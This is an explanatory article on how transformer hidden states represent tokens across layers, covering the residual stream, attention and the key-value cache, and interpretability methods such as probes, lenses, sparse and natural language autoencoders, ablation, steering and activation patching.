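# How transformer hidden states represent input tokens from layer to layer

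## How a transformer turns a token into a series of vectors

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It first turns each input token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then changes that vector one layer at a time. The vector for one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

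*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with one stack of layers for the source sentence and another for the translation. Most language models since then use a single stack in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains this version step by step.

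### From text to a first vector

A tokenizer, a program separate from the network, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "table" normally gets its own token. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split such words, for instance into "ta" + "ble", to study how a model puts a word back together. The split is artificial, but tokenizers do split many rarer words, and "ta" + "ble" is a convenient example because neither piece means "table".

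The model then looks up each token's vector in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry. In Llama 2 7B, the 32-layer model that is the main one in Busigin and Pinter's experiments, each row has 4,096 numbers. The row for "ble" is the same whether the piece before it was "ta" or "no", so at this stage the vector identifies the token but contains no information about the surrounding text.

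A token's embedding may not include its position in the text. Attention on its own ignores word order, so the designer has to add position information somewhere. Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each embedding, made of sines and cosines of the position at many different wavelengths. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) instead. These leave the embedding unchanged and rotate pairs of coordinates inside attention by an angle proportional to the position. When the model compares two rotated vectors, the result depends on the distance between the two tokens.

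### The update at each layer

Every layer has two parts, or sublayers. Attention copies information from earlier positions into the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other. Each sublayer adds a vector to the hidden state, and that added vector is its write. For a single token position the whole layer comes to

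$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $l$ is the number of the layer, $h_{l-1}$ is the hidden state that enters it and $h_l$ the hidden state that leaves it. The attention write is $a_l$ and the MLP write is $m_l$. All four vectors have the same length. The starting state $h_0$ is the embedding, plus the position vector in models that add one. The order matters a little: the MLP computes its write from $h_{l-1} + a_l$, so it already has whatever attention has just brought in. (Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so their "Layer 1" is the second layer of the model.)

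The series $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$ at one position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that, because of the repeated addition, any hidden state is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added to it so far. The paper also describes the stream as a channel through which layers communicate, and the view that it works as a shared memory comes from this description.

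Attention computes its write from three smaller vectors per position. Write $x_j$ for the hidden state at position $j$ as it enters the layer, after normalization. Learned matrices turn it into a query $q_j = x_j W_Q$, a key $k_j = x_j W_K$ and a value $v_j = x_j W_V$. For the current position $i$, the model compares its query with the key of every position up to and including $i$, and turns the results into weights:

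$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

This function, the softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The number $d_k$ is the length of a key; dividing by its square root keeps the products from growing so large that training stalls. The model then adds up the values with these weights, $\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$ to bring it back to full length. A layer does this several times in parallel, with different matrices, in units called heads, and the attention write is the sum over the heads. (With RoPE, the rotation applies to $q$ and $k$ before the comparison and leaves $v$ alone.)

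The sum stops at $i$ because a mask sets the weight of every later position to zero. In the split word, "ble" can therefore receive information from "ta", but not the reverse. If the model assembles the word, it must do so at the position of the last piece.

The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the original transformer, the vector went from 512 numbers to 2,048 and back to 512. Each layer has its own MLP, which it applies at every position.

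Normalization rescales a vector to a standard size before a sublayer uses it. A common form, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Doubling a hidden state therefore doesn't change the sublayer's input, which depends only on the hidden state's direction. In the original 2017 design, which *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) calls Post-LN, the model adds the sublayer's output to the stream and then normalizes the sum. This rescales the stream itself at every step, so the update above does not hold exactly. Modern models normalize only the copy that goes into the sublayer, which leaves the running sum unchanged.

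After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state (normalized once more, in most models) by the unembedding, a matrix with one column per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output at "ble" is a prediction of the token after "ble", so the unembedding doesn't undo the embedding, even though Vaswani and colleagues used the same weights for both. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. The best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a transformer with layers, the layers have to turn a vector that identifies the current token into one that the unembedding can use to score possible next tokens.

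### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and they ignore normalization. Suppose a model has two layers and hidden states of only three numbers, and suppose the unembedding takes the first number as the score for "ble", the second as the score for "table" and the third as the score for "cloth". The text so far is "ta" + "ble". At the position of "ble" the following happens:

| Step | Write | Hidden state afterwards |
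|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "ble" | | (1, 0, 0) |
| Layer 1, attention | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Layer 1, MLP | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Layer 2, attention | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 2, 1) |
| Layer 2, MLP | (−1, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 3) |

In layer 1, attention brings in a signal from "ta" and the MLP strengthens the result, so "table" now has the largest coordinate. A lens, a method that turns an intermediate hidden state into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, would put "table" first here. Layer 2 then shifts the vector towards tokens that might come next. The final scores are 3 for "cloth", 2 for "table" and 0 for "ble", which give probabilities of about 71%, 26% and under 4%.

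Layer 2 also erases the "ble" coordinate. The starting state had a 1 there, and the last MLP write contains a −1 that cancels it. Layers can only add to the stream, so a write stays there until a later write contains its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that real models do this. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, as a neuron would need to delete what it detects. They offered this as a possibility and added that such neurons might delete only under certain conditions.

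The example simplifies real models in two ways. First, the axes of a real model don't come with labels. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the outputs unchanged, so information is represented by directions in the space rather than by single numbers in the list. Second, the example has only three dimensions, so the coordinate that records "this word is table" also raises the probability of "table" as the next token and lowers that of "cloth". A real hidden state has enough dimensions to represent the current word separately from the prediction. In the models that Elhage and colleagues examined, the embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupied a small share of the dimensions, which left the rest free for other information.

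The roles of attention and the MLP in layer 1 resemble those in a real model. Busigin and Pinter found that in Llama 2 7B an early attention sublayer carries a signal specific to the first piece to the last piece, and the MLP in the same layer combines that signal with the embedding already there. But the attention signal pointed only weakly towards the embedding of the whole word, so the equal contributions in the table overstate attention's contribution.

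Some current models no longer use the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of large open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a stream widened to several parallel vectors, with this update:

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

$X_l$ is the stack of parallel vectors. $A_l$ blends them into one input of ordinary size for the sublayer $F_l$, and $C_l$ distributes the sublayer's output over the parallel vectors. The matrix $B_l$ mixes the vectors' old contents at every step. Its entries are non-negative and each row and column sums to one, which keeps the mixing from enlarging the state.

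The plain sum gives every layer's output equal weight, so each layer's share of the state shrinks as the state grows with depth. Attention Residuals, which *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) credits to the team behind the Kimi models, address this by weighting the outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer $l$ as $\sum_i \alpha_{l,i} v_i$, where $v_0$ is the embedding, the other $v_i$ are the outputs of earlier layers, and a softmax over depth supplies the weights. In the full version, a layer can ignore the "ble" embedding by giving it a weight near zero, without an earlier layer having to cancel it. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a less resource-intensive version that adds outputs together within blocks of four transformer layers and applies the weights to the block totals. Most research on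 hidden states concerns models with the plain sum, and its results may not apply unchanged to models that combine layer outputs differently.

### What a later position receives

Suppose the model picks "cloth" as the next token. The new position has its own residual stream, which starts from the embedding of "cloth". In each layer, it receives keys and values that the model computed from the state of "ble" as that state entered the same layer, rather than the residual stream of "ble" itself. In the original transformer, each head's keys and values had 64 numbers each, while the hidden state had 512, so each head passes on only a small part of the state.

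Attention at a later position can read only the state that entered the same layer at an earlier position. Later positions can therefore use what the MLP writes at "ble" in layer 5 only from layer 6 onwards, and what the last layer writes there can affect them only through the choice of the next token. In the invented example, layer 2 at the "cloth" position uses keys and values computed from (1, 2, 0), the state that entered layer 2 at "ble". That state still contains the "ble" coordinate, so later positions can use it even if it has been erased by the end of the stream at "ble".

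Because of the mask, new tokens never change the states of earlier ones. A model can therefore compute the keys and values for each position once and store them in a key-value cache. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate that Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers, 4 key-value heads per layer and 256 numbers per head, needs about 136 kilobytes of cache per token, while a single hidden state takes 5 kilobytes. They also tested whether the cache holds anything that the hidden states lack, using six models of up to 4 billion parameters. In every layer with ordinary full attention, keys and values recomputed from the state entering that layer matched the cached ones bit for bit. Each model generated the same 30 tokens with the cache as without it.

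That result follows from the formulas and should hold for larger models of the same design. The further claim that one stored vector per token can serve all layers needs qualification. A single multiplication turns the state entering layer 10 into that layer's keys and values, but getting those of layer 20 requires rerunning the ten layers in between with the earlier positions present. The match also failed for keys in Gemma's 29 sliding-window layers, where attention reaches back only a limited distance.

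### Three places where something might be stored

A claim that a model "stores" a fact or a word could refer to any of three things, which last for very different lengths of time.

The weights are the embedding table and all the learned matrices. After training, they stay the same for every text. If a model has learned in general that "cloth" often follows "table", that regularity has to be in the weights.

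The key-value cache belongs to one text. It grows with every token and normally lasts as long as the text does, though the DeepSeek-V4 system can also keep it on disk and reuse it when another request begins with the same words. It is what lets a model at the thousandth token draw on the tenth. (Some designs replace part of it with a state of fixed size, which the model updates as it goes.)

Each hidden state belongs to one token position and one layer, and the next layer changes it. So a claim that the hidden state at "ble" stores the word "table" applies to the vector at one particular layer.

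It is disputed whether a hidden state such as this vector "stores" content or is better described as work in progress. In the example, the "table" coordinate looks like stored content because layer 1 wrote it, layer 2 left it unchanged, and its final value is 2. Other parts of the same vector look like a calculation under way. The "ble" coordinate was gone by the last step, and the largest final value is for a word that had not yet appeared in the text. The update equation fits both descriptions, so choosing between them requires evidence of what trained models do.

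## How researchers read and alter a hidden state

Researchers study a hidden state either by reading it, which means predicting some property from it or translating it into words, or by altering it and observing how the output changes. In both cases, they run the model on a text with its weights frozen and take the vector at a chosen position and layer.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a property from a hidden state. Suppose the question is whether the state at "ble" contains information about which word "ble" completes. The researcher collects many sentences, some with "ta" + "ble" and some with "no" + "ble", saves the state at "ble" after layer 1, and labels each state with its word. A linear probe then computes

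$$p(\text{table} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts only the vector $w$ and the number $b$. Accuracy matters only on held-out examples, which the probe did not see in training, because a linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers can perfectly fit almost any labelling of 4,000 training examples, including a meaningless one.

A probe on $h_0$ gives a baseline for this question. Without a position vector, $h_0$ at "ble" is the same in both words, so the probe can do no better than always predicting the more common word. If a probe on $h_1$ is right 95% of the time, then layer 1 brought information about which word it is to that position.

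A probe can score well on held-out examples by memorizing each word's label, because the same words also appear in the training examples. Researchers can check for this with a control task. They randomly assign one of two labels to each word in the vocabulary, use that label wherever the word occurs, and train the same probe on the same hidden states. The model can't have learned these labels from text, so a probe that predicts them has memorized them. If a probe for parts of speech gets 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, most of its success could come from memorizing.

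As another check, researchers run the same probe on an untrained network with the same design but random weights. Random layers still pass each token's embedding along the residual stream and mix in information from earlier positions, so a probe may recover the previous word, for example. Only the improvement in the probe's performance from the untrained network to the trained one is evidence that training produced the representation.

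The researcher should also try to predict the property without the model, using a regression on the tokens themselves or on simple quantities such as word length, word frequency and position. A probe for how difficult a word is, for example, may be detecting how rare it is. Everything in a hidden state comes from the text and the weights, so comparing the regression with the probe tests whether the model has made the property easier to extract than it was in the input.

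Even a probe that passes all these checks tests only for the property the researcher chose in advance. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, says that a successful probe shows the property can be decoded, but the model may not use it (probes and interventions do sometimes disagree). The vector $w$ may also mix properties that occur together in the examples. "Table" is usually a noun and "noble" usually an adjective, so the probe above could be detecting part of speech. A failed linear probe shows only that no linear readout worked at that layer and position. Probes are still useful within these limits. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, cite probes that detect false statements and probes that predict whether an intermediate answer is correct.

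### Lenses

A lens needs no labels, because it uses the model's own vocabulary as the set of possible answers. The simplest is the logit lens, which Braun and colleagues credit to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in 2020. It applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to an intermediate state:

$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l))$$

The result is the prediction that the model would make if every layer after $l$ wrote nothing. In the invented two-layer example, again ignoring normalization, the logit lens gives these probabilities at the position of "ble":

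| State | "ble" | "table" | "cloth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (1, 0, 0) | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| After layer 1 (1, 2, 0) | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| After layer 2 (0, 2, 3) | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.71 |

The top token changes from "ble" to "table" to "cloth". These numbers don't show whether "table" scores highly after layer 1 as the current word or as a prediction of the next one. The lens would also rank tokens for random noise, because a softmax produces a top token for any vector.

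The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same direction for a given token as the last layer does. *J-Space* tried it on Gemma 3 4B with a prompt about "the animal that spins webs". In the lower layers the top tokens were words such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appeared only after layer 26 of 34. Perhaps the model had not got as far as the spider before then. Or perhaps it had, and represented the spider along a direction that the unembedding doesn't match. The logit lens can't distinguish these cases. (How far layers do share directions is a question for a later section.)

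The tuned lens tries to correct for a change of directions. It puts a learned matrix $A_l$ and a learned constant vector $b_l$ between the state and the unembedding, with a separate pair for each layer:

$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l))$$

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ until the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible over a large body of text. This target causes a problem in the running example. After layer 1 the state is (1, 2, 0), which contains "table" and nothing about "cloth". If "cloth" often follows "table" in the training text, a matrix that moves the second number into the third position will match the final output better than one that leaves it where it is. The tuned lens would then rank "cloth" first after layer 1, before any layer has written it.

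Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found something like this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. On a prompt where the model had to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the layers. They think the lens skips ahead because its training objective rewards correlation, so when early signals indicate what kind of token the answer will be, it gives the most likely token of that kind. They also found that in the first third of the layers, $A_l$ had almost no effect and the gain over the logit lens came from $b_l$. Since $b_l$ is the same for every input, the gain in those layers doesn't come from anything in the particular text.

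### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different correction, based on what a state causes. The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its derivatives. Here, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in the $i$-th number of a final state per unit of a very small change in the $j$-th number of the state at layer $l$. The Jacobian lens (or J-lens) uses the average of many such matrices:

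$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l))$$

To compute it, the researcher runs the model on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. For every position $t$, the derivatives measure the effect of a small change at layer $l$ on the final states at that position and at every later position $t'$. Averaging over positions and prompts leaves one matrix per layer, which then serves for any text. If $J_l$ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens again. (For Sonnet 4.5 the default version measures effects on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.)

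The Jacobian is averaged over prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word with effects specific to that text. For example, a small push along the "table" direction may make "cloth" more likely in a text about linen, "legs" in one about furniture, and "multiplication" in one about arithmetic. These effects differ from text to text, so each contributes little to the average. The effect shared across texts is that the push makes "table" itself more likely, now or later. Including later positions helps capture this effect, because a writer who has just written "table" seldom repeats it at once but may well do so a sentence later.

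The average has a cost, which Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out. An average matrix need not behave like any of the matrices that went into it, and in four open models they found that the strengths of its main directions did differ from those of the single Jacobians. For a direction $v$ of length one, they split the size of the lens's response into three factors:

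$$\|J_l v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the effect of a push along $v$ on final states. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistent the effect is across later positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across contexts. If a push along $v$ raises the score of "cloth" by 1 in half of all contexts, lowers it by 1 in the other half, and does nothing else, then $\rho_c$ is zero and the lens doesn't respond to $v$, even though the model may depend on $v$ in every context. So a concept missing from the readout may still be in the state.

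The contrast between a causal lens and a correlational one is also less sharp than it first looks. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use a theorem of Charles Stein's from 1981. If the states at a layer followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the final states were a smooth function of them, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of final states $y$ from $h$:

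$$\mathbb{E}[J] = \text{Cov}(y,h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

On this account the J-lens approximates a regression on the average of present and future final states. In a real model, the two differ for two reasons. Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states are far from Gaussian, since a few of their numbers can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The final states also depend on other positions in the text. A regression on one position's state includes the effects of other positions that vary with it, while a derivative measures the effect of changing that state alone. Yan and colleagues do include a term for the non-Gaussian part of the error. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, both this part and the part due to nonlinearity shrank towards the last layers. They take this to explain why the lens fails in the early layers.

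Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. On all six sets, the J-lens placed that concept near the top more often than the logit lens and the tuned lens did. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and large on the other four. An average over as few as ten prompts was enough for the J-lens to beat both. The tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's next token, and the J-lens was the worst. The choice of lens therefore depends on the question, and the six sets test what the J-lens was designed to do.

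All three lenses are limited to single tokens. In a transcript about blackmail, for example, the J-lens gave only the fragment "black". Its readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether those layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to detect them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A model may represent properties that have no one-word name, such as "inside a quotation" or "a line of code with an error in it". It may also represent more properties than a state has numbers, by giving each its own direction and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions without labels and without the vocabulary. It is a small network that turns a hidden state into a long list of strengths $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the state from them:

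$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is one direction in a learned dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the state has numbers. The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes every active entry. Without the second term, a large dictionary could rebuild every state exactly with meaningless entries. The columns have to keep a fixed length, or training could avoid the penalty by making the columns longer and the strengths smaller. This is the classic form of the objective; other versions enforce sparsity differently.

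With one dictionary entry for "the last piece is ble" and one for "the word is table", the autoencoder can rebuild the state (1, 2, 0) with strengths 1 and 2, at a sparsity penalty of $3\lambda$. A single entry that points along (1, 2, 0) could rebuild it with a strength of 2.24, at a penalty of $2.24\lambda$. If the two properties always occurred together in the training text, the merged entry would give a lower training loss. A sparse autoencoder therefore learns entries that rebuild the states it was given with a low sparsity penalty, and these entries need not match the units that later layers use.

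The dictionary's entries come without labels, so a researcher or another language model names each one by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this step is sometimes difficult and that the dictionaries have unpredictable gaps in what they cover. An early application, *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

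### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026. These are still trained to reconstruct the hidden state, but they use ordinary text in place of the list of strengths. One language model, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state and writes a description of it. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the state from that description alone.

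Both begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token, and the hidden state takes the place of that token's embedding. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to $l$, the layer that the state came from, and applies a learned linear map to its own layer-$l$ state at the end of the description. The two then train together to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h_l - R(d)\|^2\right]$$

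where $d$ is the description and $R(d)$ the rebuilt state. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error, because no derivative passes through a choice of words.

This loss does not require the description to be readable, or to mean what it appears to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the preceding text, and added a penalty on the verbalizer's output distribution. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the penalty as a way to prevent descriptions that the reconstructor can exploit but a human reader cannot understand. It seems to have worked, since reconstruction became only slightly worse when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions,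 shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French. This is evidence against a hidden code in the exact wording. After training on the summaries alone, the descriptions accounted for 30–40% of the variance of the states, and full training raised this to 60–80%.

The descriptions are much richer than a list of tokens, but less reliable. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included the false claim that the text referred to a particular chronicle. The rate of such false claims remained substantial throughout training. Claims were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at neighbouring positions. Researchers can check claims about the input against the input itself, but they have no such check for claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which are the claims that make the method attractive.

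A better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a better explanation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained twelve of these autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tested them at intervals. Every score improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became worse at identifying the method behind a mathematical answer and the period of a piece of old prose. A verbalizer could get a perfect score by repeating the original text word for word, because the reconstructor began as a copy of the model's lower layers and could recompute the state from that text. A reader would learn nothing from such a description about how the model had interpreted the text.

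Bazzani and Mossing also ran a comparison that resembles the raw-input check for probes. They asked Qwen3-8B for the native language of an essay's writer, the age group of a blogger or the period of a book, and gave it either the text or descriptions of its own states while reading that text. It answered more accurately from the descriptions with almost all of the 32 phrasings. This is good evidence that the states contained information the model did not report when asked. But the verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it may have inferred some of what it wrote from the state, rather than describing something Qwen had already computed.

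### Ablation

The methods so far don't change the model's computation, so they can't show what effect a state has. Ablation means removing part of the model's activity and observing what changes. The part can be a whole write, one attention head, or a single direction $v$ in the state. Subtracting $\frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}v$ from the state $h$ removes that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. A researcher can set a write to zero or replace it with its average over many texts. The average is often safer, because later layers may never have received a state without that write.

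Because the stream is a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can write the final scores as a sum with one term for each write. Subtracting a write's term removes its direct effect on the scores, but an actual ablation can also change what later layers write. In the running example, the two layer 1 writes together add 2 to the score of "table" and nothing to that of "cloth". Subtracting them from the final state (0, 2, 3), with the layer 2 writes held fixed, leaves (0, 0, 3). The probability of "cloth" rises from 0.71 to 0.91 because the score of its main competitor, "table", has dropped to 0. Layer 1 therefore appears to work against "cloth" when only direct effects are counted.

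That conclusion is wrong if layer 2 writes "cloth" because its input contains "table". Suppose it does, and that it still cancels the "ble" coordinate regardless of what else its input contains. Without the layer 1 writes, layer 2 receives (1, 0, 0), which contains no "table", so it writes only (−1, 0, 0). The final state is (0, 0, 0), and each of the three tokens gets a probability of 0.33. So "cloth" falls from 0.71 to 0.33 instead of rising to 0.91, as calculated. The calculation on paper gives only the direct effect of a write on the output. To get the total effect, the researcher has to make the change and run all the later layers again, at this position and at every later position that attends to it.

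Rerunning the layers after a removal can give misleading results. Removing a head may have little effect if another head can supply the same information, even though the removed head supplied it in the unaltered run. A large effect may not come from losing the removed content, because an unusual vector in the residual stream can make the model fail for unrelated reasons. To check for this, researchers often remove a random direction of the same size and compare the effects.

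### Steering

Steering adds a vector to the state, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and lets the model continue. The direction $v$ can come from a probe, a lens, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, or the average difference between states on two sets of texts. Braun and colleagues built directions for kinds of uncertainty by passing words of doubt and of certainty backwards through the Jacobian lens. Steering along these directions could make a model hesitate even on simple questions.

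A text description of a hidden state can also supply a direction for steering. Claude Opus 4.6, asked to complete a couplet about someone who grabs a carrot, ended its line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of its state at the end of the first line, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" (and "carrots" to "cheese"), rebuilt a state from each version, and steered the model along the difference between the two states. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

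Gurnee and colleagues use a more exact operation that exchanges two concepts. Let $V$ be the matrix whose two columns are the lens directions for the words to exchange. They compute the state's coordinates along these directions, $c = V^{+}h$ (where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which allows for directions that are not at right angles), swap the two numbers, and put the result back:

$$h \leftarrow h + V(\text{swap}(c) - c)$$

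Swapping the "table" and "cloth" coordinates in the state (1, 2, 0) gives (1, 0, 2) and leaves the "ble" coordinate unchanged. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, replacing "spider" with "ant" in this way changed the model's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. The word "ant" doesn't contain the number 6, so later layers must have used the new concept to look up or compute the answer. Such swaps often fail, however. *J-Space* reports that swaps between countries gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength.

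Steering results depend on where the direction comes from. When Gurnee and colleagues removed each lens's direction for an intermediate concept on questions with several steps, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Those two still had some effect, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, seems to go too far in holding that the logit and tuned lenses mostly lack directions useful for intervention. Successful steering shows that a direction can control the output, but at high strength it may do so by producing a state that the model would never reach by itself.

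### Activation patching

Activation patching avoids invented vectors by taking the new content from another run of the same model. In the running example a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on a text with "ta" + "ble" and save the state at "ble" after layer 1.
2. Run it on the same text with "no" + "ble" and record the probability of "cloth".
3. Repeat the second run, put the saved state in place of the one at "ble" after layer 1, and compute all the later layers from there.

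Suppose, again with invented figures, that the probability of "cloth" is 0.71 in the first run, 0.05 in the second and 0.60 with the patch. The patch has then restored $(0.60 - 0.05)/(0.71 - 0.05)$, or about 83%, of the difference, even though the earlier position still contains "no" and attention in layer 2 can read it there. So the state at "ble" contains most of what distinguishes the two runs for this prediction.

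A patch's layer and position determine how informative it is. A patch after the last layer, at the position used for the prediction, always restores 100%, because the final state alone determines the output. A patch at the embedding of "ble" restores nothing, since both runs start from the same vector there. The researcher can find the layer at which information reaches a position by patching the layers in between and seeing where the restored share rises. If the prediction comes at a later token, the researcher also has to recompute the keys and values at "ble" for every layer above the patch. Otherwise the later token will attend to cached entries from the "noble" run and the patch will appear to fail.

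Patching a whole state doesn't identify which part of it matters, because the two saved states differ in everything that distinguishes "table" from "noble", including part of speech, spelling and typical next words. A researcher can instead patch only one head's write, or only the state's component along a direction suggested by a probe or lens. If that component alone restores most of the difference, this is evidence that the later layers use the property and evidence of where it is in the vector. If it restores little, the probe may have found something that the model computes but does not use for this prediction.

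## The view that hidden states are stored content

On this view, a hidden state works as a memory. Each sublayer adds information to the residual stream, and later sublayers use it. Information counts as stored content if a layer writes it once, it persists, and later layers can read it in the same form.

### The residual stream as a shared memory

Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. A sublayer reads from it by multiplying the state by a matrix. An attention head often works with only 64 or 128 numbers, so it reads from and writes to a small subspace, made up of all combinations of relatively few directions. Two heads that write to separate subspaces don't interfere with each other, and a later layer can read one head's output without reading the other's.

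Layers only add to the hidden state, so a layer's contribution stays there until a later layer cancels it. If each layer replaced the state instead, it would have to copy forward whatever later layers use. Normalization does weaken older contributions. If the state's magnitude has doubled by a later layer, a sublayer there receives the earlier contribution at half its original strength.

Addition also connects distant layers directly. If an early layer writes with the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ and a later one reads with $W_{\text{in}}$, the product $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$ measures how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote (ignoring normalization). Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. *Talking Heads* traces such a connection in two language models, in a mechanism that suppresses some of the items in a context. Early layers write to subspaces of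 few dimensions, and later layers read from them. One such subspace in GPT-2 has three dimensions and indexes items by position. This is good evidence that some content passes between layers in a fixed form, though it comes from one mechanism.

An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. If the layers use the stream as a memory to exchange anything like that much information, different pieces have to share dimensions.

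### Features as directions, and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis describes the form in which a state could hold many pieces of information. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split it into two claims:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i a_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_i \approx b_i \cdot h$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, such as how positive the text is. Under the first claim, linear representation, the state is a sum of directions $a_i$, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Under the second, linear accessibility, the dot product of the state with a suitable vector $b_i$ recovers that strength.

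The features can be complicated functions of the text. A model needs several steps to work out that "ta" + "ble" makes "table", but it can then represent the result along a single direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) argues that this format suits neural networks because most of their computation is matrix multiplication, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature with its own direction in one step. The paper also cites the older finding that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is roughly the vector for "queen".

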